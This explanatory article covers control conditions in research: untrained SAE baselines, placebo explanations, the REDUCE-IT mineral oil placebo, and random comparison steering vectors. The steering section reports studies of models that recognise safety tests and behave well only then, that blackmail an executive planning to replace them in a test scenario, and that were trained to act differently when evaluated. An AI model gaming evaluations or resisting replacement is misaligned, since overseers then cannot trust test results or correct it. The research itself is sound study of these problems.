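Three existing metrics did not do this reliably. One, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, barely changed between the conditions. Another failed on photographs of birds but not on everyday scenes. The third, which measures whether images with similar activations remain similar after passing through the SAE, scored the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

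Two metrics designed by the researchers passed. The first matches features to people's labels for the photographs, such as "striped belly". The second uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image generator turns a plain belly into a striped one, and the feature matched to stripes should switch on. The second score fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE and for random activations.

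The matching score of an untrained SAE rises with its number of features, because a larger pool contains more lucky matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract it:

adjusted score = trained SAE's score − untrained SAE's score

Unlike the others, the two successful metrics use labels written by people, so they can't assess a feature for a concept that nobody has labelled. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would often have no labels for it.

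*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for language-model sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It measures how much a score varies when rerunning the test with a different random seed, whether the score agrees with the known answer on synthetic SAEs, and whether it distinguishes earlier from later stages of an SAE's training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends dropping them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

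### What each blank removes

An untrained network is not an empty tube. Like the DNA in an extraction kit, its structure gives the tool something to find. Some of that structure comes from language, in which most words and concepts are rare. Suppose that z is a list of the concepts present in a piece of text, mostly zeros, and that the columns of a matrix D are their directions. If the activation is x = Dz, then multiplying it by a layer's weights W gives

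Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover z even if W is random. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random layers can make their input sparser, even when the input is pure noise. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

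Because a random network keeps so much, researchers use several blanks.

| Blank | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Network with its original random weights | Everything training did | Architecture; patterns in the text |
| New random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones | The learned arrangement of the weights | Architecture; patterns in the text; typical size of the weights |
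| Random weights but trained word vectors | Learned processing of words | Learned similarities between words |
| Trained weights, but a new random vector each time a word occurs | Any consistent link between a word and its vector | Trained weights |
| Random labels for a probe | Any meaning in the labels | Trained network; the probe's ability to memorise |
| Untrained or partly random SAE | Some or all of the SAE's learning | Trained network |

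The choice of blank can change a study's conclusion. On several metrics, Heap and colleagues' trained networks looked more like networks with random weights of matched size than like the same networks before training. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who compared trained networks only with their untrained versions might mistake a difference in weight size for evidence of learned concepts. Description scores fell to nearly chance level only for the blank with random word vectors. That blank shows that the scoring can produce low scores, but it is too easy to beat.

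The results of a random-network control also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare like the word "serendipitous", so a random network may have less structure in its input to pass on.

### Placebo explanations

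An explanation can also impress readers regardless of its content. Researchers test for this with placebo explanations, which look like reasons but contain no relevant information.

The idea of placebo explanations goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. About 60% agreed when the experimenter gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed. For a bigger favour, this empty reason worked no better than giving none. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to automated recommendations and found that placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

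Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, made placebos by swapping explanations between cases. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote a short explanation of each of 60 forecasts. A judge then saw the forecast and the data behind it, chose one of four bands for the size of the error, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Some judges also saw the real explanation, and others saw one written for a different week. A swapped explanation has the same style and fluency as a real one, so it is a better placebo than an obviously empty sentence.

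| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| From another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of what it said. The evidence for this is weak. Both rises were small, and while the rise for real explanations was significant (p = 0.002), the rise for swapped ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In a similar experiment, adding real explanations to the same data did not raise confidence significantly.

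The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 fell into the same error band, so a judge who always chose that band would have been right 48% of the time, and none of the three groups did better. The experiment has no positive control, such as a hint known to help, so there is no way to tell whether the explanations were useless or the task was too hard for these judges.

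Another of their experiments found a clearer effect. The researchers corrupted the inputs to some forecasts with consumption figures that were wrong for the season, and asked the judges which forecasts were reliable. The judges caught 30% of the corrupted forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with explanations, which described the false figures as if they made sense. With explanations, they also accepted 98% of the sound forecasts instead of 95%, so the explanations seem to have made them readier to call any forecast reliable. The researchers did not swap explanations in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the content reassured the judges or whether any fluent text would have done so.

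## The mineral oil placebo in the REDUCE-IT heart trial

Many compounds barely dissolve in water, so laboratories often dissolve them in dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) before adding them to cells. A second group of cells, the vehicle control, gets the same amount of DMSO without the compound, so that comparing the two groups excludes the solvent's effect.

Researchers have generally assumed that small amounts of the solvent DMSO do nothing. Verheijen, Lienhard and colleagues (2019), in *DMSO induces drastic changes in human cellular processes and epigenetic landscape*, tested this by keeping small clumps of human heart and liver tissue in a medium with or without 0.1% DMSO, a common dose in cell experiments. Over two weeks, the activity of 2,051 genes differed in the heart tissue and 2,711 in the liver tissue. In 1,879 of the liver genes, activity more than doubled or fell by more than half. DMSO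 also changed the levels of 704 of 1,105 microRNAs, short RNAs that regulate genes, in the heart tissue and 186 of 1,033 in the liver tissue. Although these changes don't prove that DMSO harmed the cells, a laboratory that compared a drug in DMSO with untreated cells could have credited the drug with thousands of changes that the solvent had caused.

A vehicle control removes the solvent's effect from the comparison without showing what that effect was, so many laboratories add an untreated group. *Protocol for evaluating microglial phagocytosis in situ in mouse hippocampal slices* describes brain cells that look unhealthy after an injection of the solvent DMSO alone, but normal after an injection of the drug in DMSO. Cells that received no injection also look normal, which suggests that DMSO causes damage that somehow doesn't show when the drug is present. Without the uninjected group, the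 drug would seem to have improved the cells. The protocol recommends using a more concentrated drug solution to reduce the amount of DMSO injected.

Comparison with an untreated group can also reassure researchers about a placebo. In *Melatonin and Quercetin Co‐Treatment Attenuates Hepatic Damage in Diabetic Rats*, rats given only the solvents did not differ significantly from untreated rats.

### The trial and its placebo

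Icosapent ethyl is a purified form of EPA, an omega-3 fatty acid in fish oil. It lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Its maker, Amarin, funded the REDUCE-IT trial to test whether the drug also prevents heart attacks and strokes. The trial enrolled 8,179 people in 11 countries who had raised triglycerides and were already taking statins, which lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol. About 70% had cardiovascular disease, and the rest had diabetes and at least one other risk factor. The researchers randomly assigned half to 4 grams of icosapent ethyl a day and half to a placebo, and followed participants for a median of 4.9 years.

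The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke, procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack). It occurred in 17.2% of the icosapent ethyl group and 22.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.83). This 25% reduction was surprisingly large, since recent trials of other omega-3 products had found no benefit in patients on statins.

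The placebo capsules contained mineral oil, a petroleum product that people take as a mild laxative. Amarin (2018) says that it chose mineral oil because it resembles the drug in colour and consistency, and that the FDA agreed to the choice in advance.

In a laboratory experiment with a vehicle control, both groups receive the solvent, so its effect cancels out. In REDUCE-IT, only the placebo group received mineral oil, because the drug, icosapent ethyl, is itself an oil and needs no carrier. Any harm from the mineral oil would therefore have looked like a benefit of the drug.

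### What happened in the placebo group

*Cardiovascular, electrophysiologic, and hematologic effects of omega-3 fatty acids beyond reducing hypertriglyceridemia* reports that after a year, median LDL cholesterol had risen by 10.2% in the placebo group and 3.1% in the treated group. *Unraveling the discrepancies between REDUCE-IT and STRENGTH trials with omega-3 fatty acids* reports that median C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, rose by a third in the placebo group over two years, from 2.1 to 2.8 milligrams per litre.

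The cardiologist Paul Ridker led a later study of stored blood samples, *Effects of Randomized Treatment With Icosapent Ethyl and a Mineral Oil Comparator* (2022). It measured seven substances associated with atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries. Levels of all seven rose in the placebo group and barely changed in the treated group.

| Marker | Median rise on mineral oil after 12 months | Difference between the groups at the end of the trial |
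|---|---|---|
| Homocysteine | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Lipoprotein(a) | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Oxidised LDL | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Interleukin-6 | 16.2% | 19.8% |
| Lp-PLA2 | 18.5% | 26.2% |
| CRP | 21.9% | 38.5% |
| Interleukin-1β | 28.9% | 48.7% |

The mineral oil may not have caused all of this. The trial admitted only people whose LDL was between 41 and 100 milligrams per decilitre. Some probably qualified on an unusually low reading, and their LDL would have risen again anyway. The European Union's drug regulator, the EMA, suggested in its *Assessment report* (2021) that this regression to the mean might help explain why LDL rose on mineral oil in some trials of the drug and not in another. It did not think regression or ordinary variability could easily explain the rise in CRP. Regression should also have affected both groups about equally.

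Other trials suggest that the mineral oil raised the markers, rather than icosapent ethyl preventing a rise that would have occurred in everyone. MDedge's *New biomarker data add to concerns over REDUCE-IT trial* reports that Ridker and his co-authors looked at five other trials, including one with a corn oil placebo, and found no substantial changes in these markers in the placebo groups over three to five years. The comparison is rough because those patients differed from the ones in REDUCE-IT.

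Two earlier 12-week trials had shown signs of a problem with mineral oil. LDL rose by 9% in the placebo group of ANCHOR, and FDA reviewers questioned that rise before REDUCE-IT reported its results, according to NEJM. CRP rose by 17% in the same group and by 33% in the placebo group of the other trial, MARINE.

### The case that the placebo did harm

The most widely discussed explanation is that mineral oil kept some patients from absorbing their statins properly. That could raise LDL and CRP, since statins lower both. FDA tests did not settle whether this happened. Mineral oil might also affect the gut directly. In *Chronic Oral Administration of Mineral Oil Compared With Corn Oil*, mineral oil made the intestines of mice more permeable, which could promote inflammation. But it also lowered their cholesterol, the opposite of what happened in patients, so it is doubtful that the mouse results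 apply to people.

Steve Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told MDedge that the 2022 results were "the closest thing I've seen to a smoking gun in medicine". He wanted the FDA to consider withdrawing its approval of the heart claim. Robert Harrington of Stanford thought the changes might be too small to matter, but they left him less confident about the size of the benefit. He called for another trial with an inert placebo.

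The difficulty is that a trial with two groups measures only the difference between them:

placebo rate − drug rate = (placebo rate − untreated rate) + (untreated rate − drug rate)

The first bracket is the harm done by the placebo and the second is the benefit of the drug. The untreated rate, meaning the rate among similar patients who take neither capsule, cancels out, so the observed difference is 22.0 − 17.2 = 4.8 percentage points whatever that rate is.

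| Assumed untreated rate | Events caused by mineral oil | Events prevented by icosapent ethyl |
|---|---|---|
| 22.0% | 0 points | 4.8 points |
| 21.4% | 0.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 18.3% | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 17.2% | 4.8 points | 0 points |

The trial's event rates are compatible with every row, so choosing between them takes evidence from elsewhere.

### How much the oil could explain

BioPharma Dive reported in 2019 that FDA staff estimated the rise in LDL would increase cardiovascular risk by about 3%. This matches the second row, since 22.0 ÷ 1.03 is about 21.4. The hazard ratio would go from 0.75 to about 0.77, so the drug would still reduce risk by about 23%. MDedge describes the regulators' figure as 3% of the benefit, but a 3% increase in risk would account for nearly a tenth of the benefit.

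An FDA statistician told the agency's outside advisers that it would take a 20% increase to overturn the trial's conclusion, according to Healio's *FDA panel unanimously supports CV event risk reduction indication for icosapent ethyl* (2019). The figure makes sense as an increase in the placebo group's risk, because multiplying the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.83, by 1.2 gives almost exactly 1, at which point the benefit would no longer be statistically significant. The third row shows this case. The advisers voted 16 to 0 for approval, though they still had questions about the long-term effects of mineral oil. The EMA also concluded that most of the benefit came from the drug, even on worst-case assumptions.

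These estimates make it very unlikely that a 10% rise in LDL explains the whole result, but they are less informative about the other markers. The 3% figure in the FDA's briefing covered only LDL, and Ridker and his co-authors knew of no way to estimate the combined effect of all the changes.

Defenders of the trial reply that inflammation changed very little in absolute terms. *Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* points out that even after the rise, CRP in the placebo group was well below that of patients entering JUPITER, a statin trial. Interleukin-1β rose from 0.06 to 0.09 picograms per millilitre, and many readings were too low for the test to measure properly.

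Trials of anti-inflammatory drugs give mixed evidence about whether such changes matter. A drug that blocks interleukin-1β reduced cardiovascular events in the CANTOS trial. But ziltivekimab, which blocks interleukin-6, did not reduce them in a late-stage trial, according to *Pelacarsen, Ziltivekimab Miss CV End Points* (Halpern, 2026). If blocking interleukin-6 doesn't help, a 16% rise in it is a less convincing cause of heart attacks, at least in similar patients.

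The REDUCE-IT investigators also found about the same benefit whether or not placebo patients' LDL had risen. This is some evidence against the statin explanation, but it doesn't address whether the placebo caused harm in another way. The comparison also sorts placebo patients by something that happened after randomisation, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable. *A Practical Approach to the Management of Residual Cardiovascular Risk* adds that the benefit was similar for patients on water-soluble and fat-soluble statins.

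Other studies of mineral oil are of limited help. *Update of the risk assessment of mineral oil hydrocarbons in food* summarises a review of 80 studies that used it as a placebo. Most reported side effects were unrelated to the oil, apart from bowel symptoms. Only 11 studies tracked blood fats or blood pressure in people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and eight of those were small and lasted 8 to 12 weeks. ANCHOR and REDUCE-IT were much larger than these eight, and both showed a clear rise in LDL.

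The EMA also cited a dose response. In ANCHOR, for example, CRP rose by 17% on placebo and 10% on 2 grams of icosapent ethyl, and fell by 2% on 4 grams. The drug could have caused this pattern, but so could the mineral oil if the 2-gram group took mineral oil capsules to match the other groups' capsule count, since it would then have received half the placebo group's dose of oil.

### Evidence from JELIS and STRENGTH

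JELIS, an earlier Japanese trial, used no mineral oil. It randomly assigned 18,645 people with high cholesterol to a statin alone or a statin plus 1.8 grams of EPA a day. The EPA group had 19% fewer major coronary events. In MDedge's *STRENGTH trial questions CV benefit of high-dose omega-3s*, Deepak Bhatt, who led REDUCE-IT, called the worries about the placebo a "manufactured controversy" and said JELIS "completely rebuts" them.

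JELIS makes it less likely that EPA has no effect. But it had no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who was taking EPA, which can affect decisions such as when to treat chest pain. It also can't show how large the benefit in REDUCE-IT should have been. If EPA cut risk by 19% in both trials, mineral oil would have had to raise it by about 8% to produce the 25% reduction in REDUCE-IT (0.81 ÷ 0.75 = 1.08). Chance, or differences in dose and patients, could easily explain the gap between the two results.

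The STRENGTH trial, however, gives some reason to suspect the mineral oil. It tested a high dose of omega-3 against corn oil in similar patients and found no benefit. This would be strong evidence against the mineral oil if the two trials had used the same drug, but they did not. Sherratt, Libby and colleagues (2023), including Bhatt, note in *Comparative Effects of Mineral Oil, Corn Oil, Eicosapentaenoic Acid, and Docosahexaenoic Acid* that the STRENGTH product contained a second omega-3, DHA, as well as EPA.

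Patients in STRENGTH also had less EPA in their blood. *Role of omega-3 fatty acids* gives levels of about 90 micrograms per millilitre in STRENGTH, 135 in REDUCE-IT and 170 in JELIS. If EPA works only above some threshold, STRENGTH may not have reached it, but even the third of STRENGTH patients with the most EPA had no fewer events. Those patients also had high levels of DHA, which some researchers think counteracts EPA. That can't be true in every setting, because a product containing both reduced cardiovascular events in PISCES, a trial in dialysis patients.

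### Where the dispute stands

Regulators have not changed their position, and the EMA still lists icosapent ethyl as a treatment to reduce cardiovascular risk alongside a statin. No large trial against a different placebo appears to have reported results, and the new evidence in 2026 has come from further analysis of REDUCE-IT. R3i's *New from REDUCE-IT* (2026) reports that treated patients had fewer and shorter hospital stays. In August, researchers presented a follow-up suggesting that the benefit lasts for years after people stop taking the drug, according to The Biotech Times' *Amarin REDUCE-IT legacy analysis suggests durable CV benefit after IPE* (2026). Both analyses compare the original drug and mineral oil groups, so a lasting gap between them could come from lasting protection by the drug or lasting damage from the oil.

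A third group that took no capsules would have supplied the missing untreated rate. With about 4,090 patients, the same size as the other two, its difference from the placebo group would have had a margin of error of roughly 1.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether mineral oil caused the whole 4.8-point gap, but not to detect the 0.6 points implied by the FDA's estimate. These patients would also have known that they were getting nothing, which might have affected some of the softer outcomes. Corn oil capsules would have avoided that problem, provided that corn oil is itself inert. (A third group on a drug already known to work would answer a different question, whether the trial could detect a benefit at all.)

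Testing whether mineral oil raises LDL and CRP would take a much smaller trial than REDUCE-IT. ANCHOR, with about 230 patients per group, detected a 6% difference in LDL within 12 weeks. A trial of similar size could compare mineral oil with corn oil or no capsules in people taking statins, but it would be far too small to detect a difference in heart attacks.

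## Random and unrelated steering vectors as comparison conditions

Researchers who steer a language model add a vector to its activations and look for a change in its behaviour. Any large enough vector will disturb a model, so they often also test a vector of the same size that has nothing to do with the behaviour. This is roughly equivalent to a vehicle control. They can also run the same model on the same prompts with no vector added, an option the mineral oil trial lacked.

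### Making a steering vector

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made vectors that lead a model to abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or asks what the user means. For ambiguous questions, the procedure went like this:

1. Collect pairs of questions that differ in one respect. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. Adding "2006" makes it clear. The researchers used 64 such pairs.
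2. Run each question through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, the small model they mainly used, this gives a list of 2,560 numbers per question.
3. Average the lists for the ambiguous questions, average those for the clear ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Rescale the result to a length of 1.
5. While the model answers a new question, add a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

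new activations = old activations + m × vector

A positive m should make the model abstain more often, and a negative m less often. In one example, a user asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model confidently gave a wrong answer. With m at 16, the model asked which bill the user meant.

Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, but any consistent difference ends up in the vector. Itai and colleagues also made vectors from separate datasets, whose questions differed in topic and wording, and these vectors had consistently weaker effects. Even the matched pairs aren't perfect, since deleting "2006" makes a question shorter as well as ambiguous.

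### Equal length and equal dose

At m = 32, more than 10% of Qwen3-4B's responses broke down, for instance into repeated words. A model in that state may stop showing almost all behaviors, including the one the researcher hoped to suppress. Steering with a comparison vector of equal length tests whether the vector's length explains the result.

A random vector can disturb a model less than a steering vector of the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the stories that Gemma-4-31B writes towards or away from "social" events, which change the relationships between characters. At one strength, an AI annotator judged that the narrative had degenerated in 22 of 30 stories steered towards social events and in 29 of 30 steered away from them. It found no degeneration in the 30 stories steered with a random vector of the same length, so the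 random vector could not serve as a control for damage.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match vectors by their effect on the model instead. They measure how far each vector shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, using a quantity called the KL divergence. For small pushes,

KL divergence ≈ ½ × c² × s

where c is the length of the push and s is the model's sensitivity in that direction. If s is four times as large for one vector as for another, the researcher has to halve the first vector's length to give both the same dose. Luo and colleagues set every vector's length this way before looking at its effect on the behaviour under study, so they could not tune the lengths to get a better result.

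### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for that reason. Anthropic has tried to address this by suppressing the recognition and checking whether the model then behaves worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. The researchers steered with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and with contrasts between texts that introduced a scenario as fiction and texts that introduced it as real. Steering reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test.

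Anthropic compared several evaluation-awareness vectors with random ones in Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one vector, made by contrasting testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model talk less about being in a test. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this result from the system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model.

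The random controls make it unlikely that Opus 4.6 behaved worse merely because steering disturbed it. They are weaker evidence that the loss of evaluation awareness was the cause. The other evaluation vectors should have suppressed the same awareness, but they had little effect on behavior. However, they also did little to reduce talk of tests, so they may not have suppressed that awareness.

The system card also notes that steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and less than Sonnet 4.5, both unsteered. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of steering from differences between the models.

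### The bookshelf vector

In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5, a model that anyone can download. The details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article about the team's post. In the team's scenario, the model works as a company's email agent and can blackmail an executive who plans to replace it. Like Anthropic, the team steered at all layers at once. They also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that the steering hadn't wrecked it.

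One team made control vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing or ethics. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom". The vector from this pair changed GLM-5's blackmail rate about as much as a vector made to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically blackmailed someone when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it often said that it was in a test, and it did not blackmail anyone.

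General damage would not easily explain this pattern, because it should have much the same effect in both directions. The direction itself mattered, but nobody has established why. The sentences may be more related than they look. The vector comes from a single pair, so nothing is averaged out, and it contains everything the model associates with "top" and "bottom", which might include approval or status. Alternatively, GLM-5 may have been close to a tipping point in this scenario, where many small interventions could have changed the outcome.

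The intended vectors were not straightforward either, as their effects didn't always grow with steering strength. A vector could reduce mentions of tests and also make blackmail rarer in responses that didn't mention a test, although the theory predicts more blackmail once the model is unaware of being tested. The team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

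### Random directions with small effects

Comparison vectors don't always have an effect as large as the one in the bookshelf result. Itai and colleagues added random vectors to Qwen3-4B at the same lengths as their abstention vectors and saw no clear, systematic change in how often the model abstained. They ran this control only once, on 128 questions of each kind. With that many questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so they could have missed a small effect.

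A reader's replication in the discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* similarly gives scores on several personality and behaviour measures for the unsteered model and for the model steered with the original vector or a random one.

| | Unsteered | Original vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 77 | 62 | 78 |
| Openness | 84 | 68 | 87 |
| Narcissism | 21 | 30 | 23 |
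| Power-seeking | 19 | 33 | 24 |

Compared with the unsteered model, the random vector changed most measures only slightly, but it raised power-seeking by 5 points, over a third of the 14-point rise from the original vector. Another vector in the same replication lowered power-seeking by 6 points. Without the random condition, this drop would look like an improvement, but it could easily be noise because the random vector caused a change of similar size.

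Jung and colleagues found a clearer effect of a random vector in their main experiment, which used OLMo-3.1-32B. They generated 100 stories in each condition and measured the average share of social events per story. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
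| Random vector, against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Towards social events, against the random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Away from social events, against the random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The intended vector clearly had a larger effect than the random one. But the random vector made social events rarer, so using it as the only baseline would overstate the effect of steering towards them and understate the effect of steering away from them. At strength 16, the apparent effect of steering towards social events would be 23.7 points instead of 17.1.

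Steering in both directions helps separate these effects. Half the difference between +17.1 and −24.4 is 20.7 points, the part of the effect that reverses with the vector. Their average, −3.6 points, is the part that doesn't reverse and may reflect general disturbance. Jung and colleagues used only one random vector and didn't test its opposite, so it is unclear whether its 6.6-point effect came from disturbance or from something particular to that direction.

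### Three families of comparison vectors

Luo and colleagues tested a vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a user who is wrong. They built it from 128 pairs of texts, and it shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 on their scale. They compared this vector with 960 others from three families, all at the same dose.

| | Fully random | Random within the model's main activity | Shuffled |
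|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Draw every number at random | Mix at random the eight directions in which activations vary most | Use the same text pairs, but flip a coin to decide which text to subtract |
| What it keeps | Dose | Dose; the directions the model uses most | Dose; the texts; the method of construction |
| What it removes | Any link to the texts or to the model's usual activity | Any deliberate link to the behaviour | The consistent order of subtraction |
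| Effect that 95% of vectors stayed below | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Vectors with at least the intended vector's effect | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |

Of the comparison conditions, the fully random vectors had the smallest effect. They still moved the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as far as the intended vector did and in the same direction.

Vectors drawn from the model's main activity had effects much closer to that of the intended vector. This may help reconcile Anthropic's results with those on GLM-5. A vector made by contrasting two real sentences probably lies closer to the directions a model normally uses than a random vector does, so it could have a larger effect even if its subject is irrelevant. Neither group reports matching its vectors by KL divergence, so differences in dose could also explain the gap.

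To decide whether the intended vector stood out, Luo and colleagues calculated for each family

p = (1 + comparison vectors with at least as large an effect) ÷ (1 + all comparison vectors)

This gives 1 ÷ 321, or 0.003, for the first two families and 5 ÷ 321, or 0.016, for the shuffled vectors. Correcting for testing three families raised the first two values to 0.009 and left the third at 0.016. The threshold had been set in advance at 0.01, so the vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third.

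The intended vector also had to stand out on the questions where it worked worst, since a good average can hide harm to a few answers. It failed that test against all three families. This failure is weak evidence against the vector, because it is unknown how often the test would detect a good one.

### Why shuffled vectors can be too similar

A shuffled vector is a useful comparison because it comes from the same texts by the same method, but shuffling doesn't reliably remove the direction under test. This problem can be worst when the original pairs are most consistent. Suppose all 128 pairs gave exactly the same difference, and a coin flip set the sign of each one. One sign would usually be slightly more common, so the average would be a short copy of the intended vector or of its opposite. Matching the dose would then lengthen it into a full copy.

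Real pairs are messier, but shuffling them can still produce vectors similar to the intended one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposites. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the intended vector. The four that outperformed it were closely related to it, with similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues kept their original conclusion, but these four vectors are weak evidence that an unrelated direction would work as well.

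They give a formula for predicting the problem:

spread of the cosine similarities ≈ typical size of a pair's difference along the intended vector ÷ typical size of its whole difference

For this vector the formula gives 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58. Fully random vectors had a spread of 0.014. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them won't necessarily help. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, simulated spreads ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

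In a later experiment, the researchers reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, so anything that all the pairs share cancels completely. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed every comparison in both models tested, which shows that a good vector can pass. A vector for removing toxic language passed in one model but not the other. None of these three passes held when the statistical assumptions behind the shuffling were loosened slightly.

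The 960 vectors also show how much a direction can differ from the intended one and still work.

| Cosine similarity with the intended vector | Average effect, as a share of the intended vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A vector about 73 degrees away from the intended one (a cosine similarity of 0.30) still had almost three quarters of its effect. Outperforming fully random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researcher has found the only direction for a concept. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool families that differ in other ways.

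### Effects that random vectors cannot explain

A steering vector can have a larger effect than every random vector and still do something other than what it was designed to do. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). On new questions with the same lettering, steering with these vectors shifted the model's preference towards the intended answer by 4.63 more than steering with five random vectors did on average.

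A follow-up test changed the lettering to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the vectors represented the social judgement, the shift should have followed the meanings to their new letters. Instead, it was 3.00 towards the old letters and −0.33 towards the intended meanings, so the vectors had largely captured a preference for particular letters. This doesn't happen to every vector. In a different set of moral questions, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

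Testing more random vectors would not have revealed the mistake, because none of them contains a preference for a letter. The mistake showed up only in a test where the two explanations predict different answers.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on their anti-sycophancy vectors. They took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one from a user who was wrong and one from a user who was right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model more likely to correct the mistaken user. In three of them, it also made the model less likely to agree with the user who was right, so the vectors may have made the models contradict users rather than correct errors.

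### Using many vectors

Unlike a drug solution, which contains its vehicle, a steering vector doesn't contain the random vector used as its control, so each may have effects of its own. Subtracting the random vector's effect from the steering vector's can therefore distort the result, as it did for the social events. Reporting the unsteered model's results alongside both avoids this and requires only one more set of runs.

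A single comparison vector gives almost no information about the effects comparison vectors usually have. By Luo and colleagues' formula, the smallest possible p with one vector is 1/2. A researcher needs 19 vectors to reach 0.05, and 299 to reach 0.01 with a correction for three families. The GLM-5 team tested many unrelated contrasts, so the natural next step in judging an evaluation-awareness vector is to rank its effect among the effects of those contrasts, with the same number of runs for each vector so that chance affects them all equally.

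Researchers who try several intended vectors and report the strongest need to account for that selection. If five intended vectors have no more effect than the comparison vectors, the chance that at least one lands in the top 5% of the comparison distribution is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A fairer test would compare the best of the five with the best of five comparison vectors, over many repeated draws. Anthropic's result for Opus 4.6 depended on one vector out of several, so this kind of check would be useful there.

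A positive control would also help. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data it handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. A vector that suppresses evaluation awareness should make this model stop writing the hints in tests, and the paper reports that steering did make it act as if deployed. If the bookshelf vector also removed the hints, it would probably be affecting the model's evaluation awareness. If the hints remained but the vector still changed how often such a model resorted to blackmail, it would have to be doing so in some other way.

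## The St John's wort trial and the need for a known effective drug

Patients in drug trials often improve a good deal on placebo. In a 2002 trial of St John's wort, a herb that many people take for depression, depression scores in the placebo group fell by about 40%. Neither the herb nor sertraline, an established antidepressant, did better than placebo on the trial's main measures. Since the trial didn't detect a benefit from a drug known to work, it may also have missed a benefit from the herb.

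### What a placebo group measures

*The Powerful Placebo* (1955) did much to spread the belief that placebos are a powerful treatment. In it, Henry Beecher collected 15 studies of 1,082 patients with conditions including pain after surgery, seasickness and the common cold. On average, 35% of the patients got satisfactory relief after taking a placebo.

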